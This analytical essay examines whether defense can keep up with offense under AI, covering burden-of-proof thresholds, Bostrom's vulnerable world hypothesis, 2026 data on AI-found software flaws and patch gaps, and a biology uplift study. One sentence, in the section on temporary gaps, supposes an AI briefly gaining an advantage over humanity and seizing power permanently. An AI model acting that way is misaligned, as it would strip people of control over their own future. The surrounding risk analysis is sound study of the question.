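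At least two of the causes could differ for a power grid. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an estimate by Ralph Langner, an expert on industrial control systems, that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because the damage had to look like the result of unreliable equipment. A group that wants a blackout everyone notices doesn't need to spend that money. Skilled labor was also the main cost on both sides, and AI can now do some of the hackers' share of it. The need for spies who know the machinery is more likely to remain. Slayton notes that Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and 2016. Those attacks are a closer precedent, but an analyst would still have to work out what they cost and how much AI has changed that cost.

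## How strong the evidence must be when a mistake cannot be undone

Optimists and pessimists can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Tabarrok argued that, after centuries of stability, it falls on anyone who predicts that AI will upset the balance. Pessimists answer that it falls on anyone who would rely on defense, because a mistaken belief in safety could kill millions of people.

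The burden of proof determines which side must supply evidence before others accept its view or act on it. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (Solum, 1994) connects this burden with uncertainty. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, a court still has to rule for someone, and it can set the burden according to which error would be worse. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

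*On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, an economic analysis of courts, points out that when it is easy to punish people, they also avoid harmless acts that a court might punish by mistake. The best burden of proof balances the loss of those acts against the harm that punishment deters. Rules for dangerous technologies involve the same tradeoff, since a rule that stops a weapons project may also stop a vaccine.

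Tabarrok's record is evidence about how likely a disaster is, and the size of the disaster is a reason to be careful. An engineer who learns that a dam stands above a city should inspect the concrete again, even though she has no new reason to think it is weak.

### Believing and relying

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that how sure we need to be of a hypothesis before accepting it depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs strong evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison, but much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Since no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, Rudner concluded that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

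Isaac Levi objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave other people to act on them. Rudner had tried to answer Jeffrey's objection in advance, writing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%. This reply is weak, because a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain is expressing her confidence and needn't first accept a separate hypothesis about it.

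Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Her example is research on whether dioxins, which are toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed animals to count as an effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Tests of defenses involve similar choices. A company that counts only confirmed break-ins will report a stronger defense than one that also counts suspected break-ins.

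Douglas agrees that values have no direct place in the argument for what is true. Neither wanting a defense to work nor fearing the result if it fails makes it more likely to work. So analysts should base a probability on the evidence alone, as nearly as they can, and can report how the result changes under a stricter or looser count. The probability needed before acting depends instead on how much harm an error would do, so an optimist can consistently believe that defense will probably hold and still refuse to rely on it.

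### A threshold for relying on defense

To rely on defense, in this sense, is to let a dangerous technology spread in the expectation that protection will keep up. The alternative is to restrict the technology, and suppose for now that restriction costs nothing and prevents the disaster. Relying on defense gains *G* if the defense holds and loses *L* if it fails. If the defense holds with probability *p*, the expected gain is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. The gain is larger only when

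*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

| Gain if defense holds | Loss if defense fails | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 1 | 999 | 99.9% |

Suppose relying on defense yields a gain of *G* = 1 if it holds and a loss of *L* = 99 if it fails. Someone who is 90% sure that defense will hold should not rely on it, because the expected result is 0.9 − 9.9, a loss of 9. The break-even probability is 99%, and people who especially want to avoid the worst outcome would demand a higher one.

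Such high probabilities are hard to justify, because the analysis behind them may contain a mistake. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. They had calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. But American scientists were wrong about the Castle Bravo test in 1954, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recalls in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). They predicted an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

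Suppose an analysis gives a defense a 99.9% chance of holding, but there is a 2% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the true figure is 50%. The overall chance that the defense will hold is then 98.9%, just short of the 99% threshold.

### Costly restrictions and reversible mistakes

Restriction usually does some harm, for example by delaying new medicines. If that harm is worth *C*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *C*) / (*L* + *G*). With the same gain of 1 and loss of 99, a harm of 20 lowers the threshold from 99% to 79%, and a harm of 49 lowers it to 50%.

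The threshold also falls if restriction would not prevent the disaster, perhaps because other countries would build the technology anyway. *L* includes only the loss that restriction would avoid. If a restriction that did no harm of its own would avoid a tenth of the 99, the threshold would be about 91%.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives an extreme example of the harm restriction can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure aging. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if it goes well. Building it then raises life expectancy even if the chance of killing everyone is 97%.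 In the formula, *L* is 40 years and *G* is 1,360, so the required chance of success is only about 3%. If superintelligence would add just 20 years, the required chance would be 67%.

Bostrom asks whether to build a technology, but the same arithmetic applies to relying on a defense. The 97% figure assumes that only people already alive count and that the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it. If waiting makes it safer, the best choice in his model is often to delay, typically by less than ten years. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Anyone who also counts future generations will give *L* a much larger value.

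A government needs less confidence in a defense if it can reverse its decision, because it would lose less if the defense failed. If it would notice the failure and withdraw after losing 1 instead of 99, it would need only a 50% chance that the defense holds. If it had only a 90% chance of noticing in time, the average loss from a failed defense would be 10.8, and it would need about a 92% chance that the defense holds. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* observes that people usually make technologies safer by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, but that this method is mostly unavailable when an early failure could be a catastrophe.

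Some decisions are harder to reverse than they look. A company can switch off an AI service that is helping attackers and still be unable to recall a weapon design that thousands of people have copied.

### Temporary gaps and accumulated risk

O'Keefe replied to Tabarrok, in part, that an attacker who can win permanently needs an advantage only for as long as the attack takes, because a defense that catches up later cannot undo the result. He was thinking mainly of an AI that briefly gains an advantage over humanity and uses it to take power permanently. He added that an attacker who expects to lose an advantage soon has a reason to attack immediately, so a credible forecast that defense is about to catch up could make the time before it does more dangerous.

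Over an interval of 30 years, a 1% yearly chance of ruin adds up to

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

A 99% chance of getting through those 30 years requires a yearly risk below about 0.034%, or one in 3,000. Showing this from the past record alone would take around 9,000 years without a disaster.

The total risk depends heavily on how quickly defense catches up. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. If the yearly risk takes ten years to halve, the total is about 14%.

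Restricting a technology also lets risk accumulate. In Bostrom's analogy, a heart patient who refuses surgery faces a small chance of dying every day, and a world that gives up a protective technology remains exposed to the harms it would have prevented.

### A technology that no defense could match

The gap may also never close. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably solve global problems,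 and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He estimates that persuading half of them to give up the idea might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether ruining civilization would take thousands of attackers or just one. The danger would end if someone invented affordable protection, but that may be impossible for some weapons.

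Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and widespread magnesium sands, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and anyone who learned enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight. On that planet, an argument from past trends would be reassuring until someone made this discovery. The example is invented, so it shows only that a long safe record is compatible with a vulnerable world.

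Critics reply that dangerous inventions have antidotes. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* suggests that cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or improvements to the human immune system could each defeat bioterrorism. It also argues that faster progress shortens the time between a weapon and its antidote. If a weapon is ten years away and its antidote twenty, doubling the speed of research cuts the gap from ten years to five. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance of disaster during the gap falls from about 10% to 5%. However, that benefit disappears if attackers also work twice as fast and the yearly risk doubles. The argument also assumes that every dangerous invention has an antidote, and Bostrom worries that one might not.

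The other main objection is to Bostrom's remedy. He thinks states might need to watch everyone to protect the world against every easy-nukes black ball. He describes a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output. Governments might need to build it in advance, since an attack could come with only hours or days of warning. A strong global authority would have to ensure that no country opted out.

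*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that such a government would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation, including the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10% of the world's people. A surveillance state that fell into the wrong hands would have no rivals to resist it and would have reasons to develop dangerous weapons to stay in power. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create more of the people surveillance is meant to catch, though this is a conjecture, since his main illustration is a character in a novel. He proposes mapping possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them.

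A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance. Bostrom warns of "turnkey totalitarianism" and takes no position on whether the protection would be worth the risk. He says only that the hypothesis is one reason in favor of such powers, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is.

### Whether large stakes can justify anything

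As the loss *L* grows, the threshold approaches 100%, and for a large enough loss no evidence would be sufficient. By the same reasoning, a slight chance of a black ball could justify watching everyone on Earth. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, cautions that "bad cases make bad law," meaning that people who reason from very unlikely extremes may choose bad policies. It adds that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage.

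Large stakes do less to raise the threshold when restriction also risks catastrophe. Suppose a surveillance state would prevent the disaster but has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that is equally bad. That adds 0.05 × 99, or about 5, to the harm of restriction, and the threshold for relying on defense falls from 99% to 94%. If both catastrophes were a million times worse, the threshold would be about 95%. When both choices risk equally bad catastrophes, the size of the catastrophes barely affects the decision, and the better choice is usually the one that makes catastrophe less likely.

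Large stakes also don't make a disaster more likely, so pessimists still need evidence for their probabilities, and they need more of it for measures with larger downsides. Suppose the technology brings a gain of 1 if defense holds and a loss of 99 if it fails. A restriction that prevents the loss but gives up the gain and causes a further loss of 20 is justified only if defense has more than a 21% chance of failing. A measure that causes a loss of 0.1, keeps the technology's benefits and prevents a tenth of the loss is worth taking if that chance is above about 1%. Bostrom lists several narrow measures whose downsides might be this small, such as background checks on staff in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials and equipment.

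## Software security: finding flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes

When hackers disable a hospital's booking system, the hospital can restore it and tighten its security before the next attack. Most software security failures can be reversed in this way, so relying on defense requires less confidence here than it would against an engineered pandemic. There is also far more evidence, because companies publish the flaws they fix and attackers leave traces on the machines they enter. If a convincing case that defense will win can be made in any field, it should be possible in software.

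### From sparse to dense sampling

Timothée Chauvin makes the best case so far for how defense could outpace offense in software security. There is far more code than human experts can examine, so attackers and defenders have each looked at only a small part of it, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. The two sides rarely looked at the same part, so defenders seldom fixed the flaws that attackers had found.

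Fuzzers did little to change this. Setting one up for each program takes work, and many critical programs have had little of their code fuzzed. Attackers could also find out which code defenders had left untested and concentrate on that.

An AI model can read a new program with almost no preparation. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview in a few months, and nobody had searched most of the code in such projects for flaws before. Chauvin calls this dense sampling. As defenders get closer to finding every flaw, they will already have found almost anything an attacker finds, and attackers run out of zero-days that only they know about. The effect is stronger if developers search a program before releasing it, because then users have no fixes to install.

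This protects people only if defenders find nearly all the severe flaws, software maintainers fix them, and users install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Data from 2026 bear on each step.

### How many flaws are left

Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code, because too few remain. He argues that Mythos found thousands of flaws mainly because it was the first to look, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for anyone reading the right lines. He makes exceptions for a few types, such as errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

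Even if he is right, 75% is not enough when attackers search independently. In the flaw model, a program with 20 severe flaws would have five left. An attacker who also has a 75% chance of finding each flaw has a 98% chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed. If the attacker's chance of finding each flaw is only 10%, that figure is still 40%. To reduce the stronger attacker's chance of success to 10%, defenders would have to find about 99.3% of the flaws.

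It may be too pessimistic to assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. Chauvin expects an attacker and a defender who use the same AI model on the same code to find many of the same flaws. Whether the assumption is too pessimistic therefore depends largely on whether a different model, or the same model used differently, finds different flaws.

An experiment at Arizona State University suggests that it does. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili, a professor there, who worked with his undergraduate students to find flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The team compared its results with a press report that Mythos had found 479 flaws in the kernel. With older GPT models, the students found about 300. The total rose to about 600 when they gave three of these models a more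 structured way of working, similar to the one used with Mythos, and to about 1,000 after they trained the models on the properties of known flaws.

Mythos can have found at most 479 of those 1,000 flaws, or 48%. If the students' flaws were a fair sample of all the flaws in the kernel, Mythos found no more than about 48% of the total. That makes 70–80% look high, but it doesn't refute Chauvin, because his guess covers only severe flaws and includes flaws that defenders had found by other methods. The kernel's maintainers also can't have confirmed all the students' flaws, since the students were finding them faster than they could write them up. Still, the result shows that an attacker with an older model and a good method can find many flaws.

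Firefox is another reason for doubt. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but it would still have been badly wrong to conclude after version 148 that few flaws remained.

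Microsoft also shows no sign of running out of flaws to fix. WeLiveSecurity counts 169 flaws in the company's monthly release of fixes for April 2026, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, although only 208 of June's were in Microsoft's own products. Chauvin's forecast would fit a peak followed by a decline, but it also fits a rise if the search is still spreading to new code, so these totals can't yet distinguish a shrinking stock of flaws from a very large one.

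### From a finding to a fix

The best public record of what happens after discovery is Anthropic's dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. These were the counts on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
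| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Part of the backlog builds up before anyone reports the flaws to maintainers. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through their review. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check. More than 4,000 confirmed flaws had therefore not been reported through the program. Some of these were duplicates or bugs that maintainers would decline to fix, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest.

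In May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, it gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the fixes using Claude and probably misses some. Many maintainers, often volunteers, were also already overloaded, and several asked the company to slow down.

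The first reason, the 90-day window, can't explain most of the delay. By November 2 every report from May was more than 160 days old, and even if all 629 fixes had gone to those 1,596 flaws, 61% of them would still have had no known fix. Unannounced fixes and double counting may explain some of the delay. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company discovered that many of its findings were duplicates and stopped counting them.

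Overload is the most likely main cause. Once maintainers get to a severe flaw, they take two weeks on average to fix it, according to the May figures. That average covers only flaws already fixed, so it leaves out the long waits for the rest.

### What the critics dispute

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it weird that maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws and thought there was "something fishy about the data." He objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details, and he denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. One of his readers replied that he couldn't know that without the details either. The Arizona State result gives Schneier some support, since older models using a better method exceeded the Mythos count.

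Anthropic has since published more. It keeps a ledger in which each finding gets a coded fingerprint, so that outsiders can later check that the company really had the finding on the date it claims. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, audited this ledger when the project was almost five months old. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that it listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard claimed 421. It also listed 247 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates, which made him question the company's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were real. (Anthropic's definition of "real" includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers choose not to fix.)

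Garrity's most useful comparison is between Claude's severity ratings and those of the software's maintainers. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know whether an outsider can reach the faulty code. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous, and defenders have removed fewer dangerous flaws, than the headline numbers suggest.

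He also found 18 flaws that someone else had fixed before Anthropic reported them. He rightly presents this as a drawback of slow reporting, but it also shows that separate searches sometimes find the same flaws, as Chauvin's argument requires. How often the other searchers are attackers is unknown.

### Released fixes and installed fixes

Anthropic describes the fixed flaws as "patched upstream," meaning fixed in the code kept by a project's own developers, which other companies copy into their products. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificate of a bank's website. The developers fixed the flaw, but a home router that contains wolfSSL is safe only after its manufacturer has built the new version into an update and the owner has installed it.

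The patch gap is the time between a flaw becoming known or fixed and the fix running on the machines at risk. It can be very long. Chauvin notes that manufacturers rarely update internet-connected appliances and industrial equipment, and that some older devices cannot be updated at all. Updates can also break things, so a careful administrator tests them before installing them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

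Firefox avoids most of these delays because Mozilla itself searches the code for flaws, fixes them and sends the fixes to users, whose browsers normally update themselves. Mozilla could therefore put 271 fixes into a single release, while maintainers across 680 open-source projects had made 629 in about a year. Companies that work on their own code are also fast. Customers used Anthropic's Claude Security to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it went on sale. Anthropic says they were faster than open-source maintainers mainly because they own the code.

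The same AI can therefore favor defense in browsers but help defenders much less with routers, which is why even Chauvin expects trouble in the short run.

### How fast attackers exploit flaws

Google's security firm Mandiant estimates the average time to exploit, which is how long after the release of a fix attackers first use the flaw. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives the earlier figures, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives the latest:

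| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2025 | about −7 days |

A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation began before a fix was available. This limits how much faster patching can help, since users can't install a fix until it has been released.

Part of the apparent acceleration in the series may come from a change in which flaws are in the sample. In 2023, 70% of the 138 flaws in the sample were zero-days when attackers first used them. For example, if attackers exploit half the flaws in a sample 30 days before the fix and the other half 30 days after it, the average time from fix to exploitation is zero. If the share of zero-days rises to 62%, the average drops to about −7 days, even though attackers are no quicker to exploit flaws after a fix is published.

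The dates are also rough. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that victims often don't disclose when an attack happened, or give only the month or quarter. The sample contains only exploited flaws, which the security company Rapid7 puts at 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

AI can't explain most of the decline. The average had already fallen to five days in 2023, and Chauvin says AI's ability to write working exploits was still at an early stage at the start of 2026. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and he blames most intrusions on ordinary human and systemic failures.

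AI could have more effect on the number of flaws that attackers use. In 2025 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added about 240 entries to its list of flaws under attack, while experts rated about 4,000 new flaws as critical. Chauvin thinks attackers ignored the other critical flaws mostly because they lacked the time to write exploits for them. If AI agents write the exploits, attackers' lack of time will no longer protect organizations, and fixing only the few flaws they expect criminals to choose will no longer be enough.

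### A campaign against print servers

In late August 2026, attackers exploited two new flaws on a large scale in PaperCut, a program that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing. The attacks had begun by August 26, according to Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF* (2026). PaperCut published a warning on August 27 and an emergency fix on August 28. The security company watchTowr (2026) then found a way around the fix, and PaperCut had to issue another.

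GreyNoise (2026), a company that runs decoy machines to observe attackers, reconstructed what one attacker did next. On the afternoon of August 31, a person who probably speaks Russian downloaded the versions of PaperCut before and after the fix. His AI agents compared the two to find what had changed, then wrote and tested an attack. Just under four hours after starting, he controlled a real server in Australia. The next morning he set hundreds of agents to work, using OpenAI's Codex software to run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They entered 11 organizations in 26 seconds. By the evening of September 2, they had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries.

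The main attack began only about four days after the fix was released, so an organization that installed updates every two weeks could have kept to its schedule and still been a victim.

Other defenses held up better. The attacker gained full control of the wider network at only 12 of the 440 victims, and in at least one case a firewall run by Cloudflare kept his agents out. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still works. That is reasonable, but he could probably have taken over more networks, since he didn't immediately follow up on every break-in. Where he did gain full control, it took him between five minutes and about two and a half hours, including seven minutes at one American high school.

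He stole credentials from 280 of the 440 victims, and wherever he gained full control, he copied all of the organization's stored credentials. GreyNoise doesn't know whether he planned to hand this access to others or use it himself for data theft or ransomware. The harm can be counted only in break-ins and stolen credentials, because there are no figures for money lost or services interrupted.

### The PHP flaws

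The other large case of the autumn began much better for defenders. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that AI found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, and that, according to OpenAI, attackers did not yet know of them. The flaws had been in the code for years. In August, an OpenAI-funded audit showed that an attacker could use them to take over a server, and the people involved kept this secret while they prepared a coordinated release.

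Details leaked before the release, and PHP's maintainers published the fixes on October 21. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reports that one of the company's decoy machines had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days earlier. Defenders therefore lost a lead of at least six weeks just before the fixes were ready.

Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws, but a rough hint may have been enough. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a secret flaw when he told them only roughly what it was about. If a rumor is enough, the custom of keeping a flaw secret among dozens of people until everyone is ready may no longer work.

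Attacks multiplied within minutes of the announcement. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports Cloudflare's counts of attempts: thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late that evening. Amazon now argues that companies should measure their time to patch in hours, but many were far from patching that fast. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that server operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it was in place. Many servers also run outdated versions, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

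Yet by October 22 nobody had confirmed a break-in. One company, whose firewall protects more than five million websites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts and probes and knew of no site that had been compromised. Such a firewall can reject the attack before it reaches the faulty code, so the provider can protect all its customers at once without the site owners doing anything. This protects sites that have such a firewall during the patch gap.

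One day without a confirmed break-in is still weak evidence, because among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed.

### Organizations that patch slowly

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that most organizations are more like PaperCut's victims than like Mozilla. It relies on existing surveys and economic reasoning and has no experiment of its own. Its most telling evidence is a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

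The paper suggests that this neglect may have been rational, because the few skilled attackers preferred richer targets. The cost of labor has protected low-value targets, and AI is lowering that cost. If an attack on a dental practice has a 10% chance of yielding a $5,000 ransom, its expected value is $500, so a criminal who would have to spend $2,000 worth of labor on it leaves the practice alone. If AI agents can do the work for $50, the attack becomes profitable even though the dentist's defenses haven't changed.

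Such firms will probably spend more once attackers arrive, but the paper notes that they tend to do so after a successful attack, so they still suffer the first round of losses. Models in which defenders match the attackers' investment don't describe these firms well.

The victims GreyNoise reported fit this account. Of the 440 servers, 204 belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies, and 21 to charities and religious groups. This may only reflect who buys PaperCut, as GreyNoise says. The campaign shows that one person can now attack hundreds of small targets in two days, but a single campaign isn't enough to show that such attacks are becoming more common.

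Some measures can help organizations like these without making each of them good at security. A school that rents its software as an online service leaves the patching to the vendor, which has one system to update instead of thousands. The number of slow patchers may therefore fall even if none of them becomes faster.

### What happened when AI agents fought each other

*Cybersecurity AI* comes closest to a controlled test of AI attack against AI defense. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4, so there were 46 attempts at each role.

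| Result | Share of the 46 attempts |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained some access | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept the system fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no attacker got in | 15.2% |

Defense is well ahead of offense if any fix counts as a success, and the difference is statistically significant. The lead disappears under stricter definitions of success. A defender who fixes a website by taking it offline has helped the attacker, so the stricter definitions are closer to what a hospital needs.

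With only 46 attempts, though, the stricter results are very imprecise. The gap between 28.3% and 23.9% is consistent with anything from a defender lead of about 14 percentage points to an attacker lead of about 22 points. The strictest count is also unfair to defense. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers, but only seven of those count as defended, because on the other 26 the defending agent had fixed nothing or had disrupted a service.

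The setup favored defenders by giving them full control of their machines from the start while attackers got only an address, but it also gave defenders only 15 minutes, less than they have in real life. The model dates from May 2025, and both sides now have much stronger ones. The experiment is cheap enough to repeat with each new generation of models, and a series of results would be more informative than this one.

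### Measurements that would settle the matter

If Chauvin's argument is right, successive models should find fewer and fewer severe flaws in the same code. Researchers can test this by counting the new severe flaws each model finds per million lines of code that someone has already reviewed. Counts of 40, 10 and then two would mean the stock of flaws is running out, while counts of 40, 35 and 45 would mean it isn't. Maintainers should judge the severity, given how far Claude's ratings were from theirs, and researchers should count flaws in newly written code separately to see whether programmers are still adding to the supply. Anthropic's running total can't be used for this test because it mixes code that models have searched before with code they are searching for the first time.

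The measure for the patch gap is the share of exposed machines that had the fix before attackers began using the flaw on a large scale. Researchers can often tell from outside which version a server runs, so they could have counted how many PaperCut servers on the internet had a working fix on the morning of September 1, when the main attack began. Without that count, 440 break-ins could mean that nearly everyone had patched in time or that hardly anyone had. A rise in the share from 30% to 90% over several years of such incidents would be strong evidence that deployment is catching up. For zero-days the share is always 0%, so the number of zero-days has to be reported alongside it.

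Finally, somebody would need to record losses and security spending by type of victim, because totals can mislead. If yearly losses at large companies fell from $10 billion to $5 billion while losses at schools, clinics and small firms rose from $2 billion to $6 billion, the total would fall by $1 billion, but most organizations would be worse off.

Good results on the first two measures would not guarantee a good result on the third. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and they often used other routes, such as persuading an employee over the phone to let them in. Chauvin thinks these intrusions may remain a serious problem long after zero-days run out, and he expects AI to raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people, perhaps tenfold or more.

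## Biosecurity: whether protection can keep up with engineered pathogens

The PaperCut attacker needed hundreds of AI agents to break into 440 servers, but someone who releases a contagious germ needs to do nothing more, because infected people pass it on. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that this favors attackers, because defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. Unless they do so extremely fast, which he says rarely happens, much of the damage occurs first.

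Suppose an unchecked outbreak doubles every three days. In 30 days it grows about a thousandfold. In 100 days, the most ambitious current target for producing a new vaccine, it would double 33 times, enough to go from one case to everyone on Earth. Real outbreaks slow before that, as people stay home and fewer are left to infect. But a one-week delay at the start still leaves a government with five times as many cases.

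The costs also favor the attacker. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, head of biosecurity at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin published in October 2025. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Researchers once made a related virus for about $100,000. Even if a terrorist had to spend ten times that much, the defender would spend $1,000 for each dollar the attacker spent.

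That comparison assumes that the terrorist succeeds. A rich defender may also be able to pay for protection despite a bad cost ratio, as the United States could easily afford the vaccine. Snyder-Beattie therefore considers separately whether a city could protect most of its people if it were willing to pay, and he thinks it could.

### Whether AI has helped novices in the laboratory

Amodei also worries about who could attack. People with the skill to make a dangerous pathogen usually have careers and a lot to lose, and people who want to kill at random usually lack the skill, which AI could supply. He reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

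In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

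Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analyzing genetic sequences.

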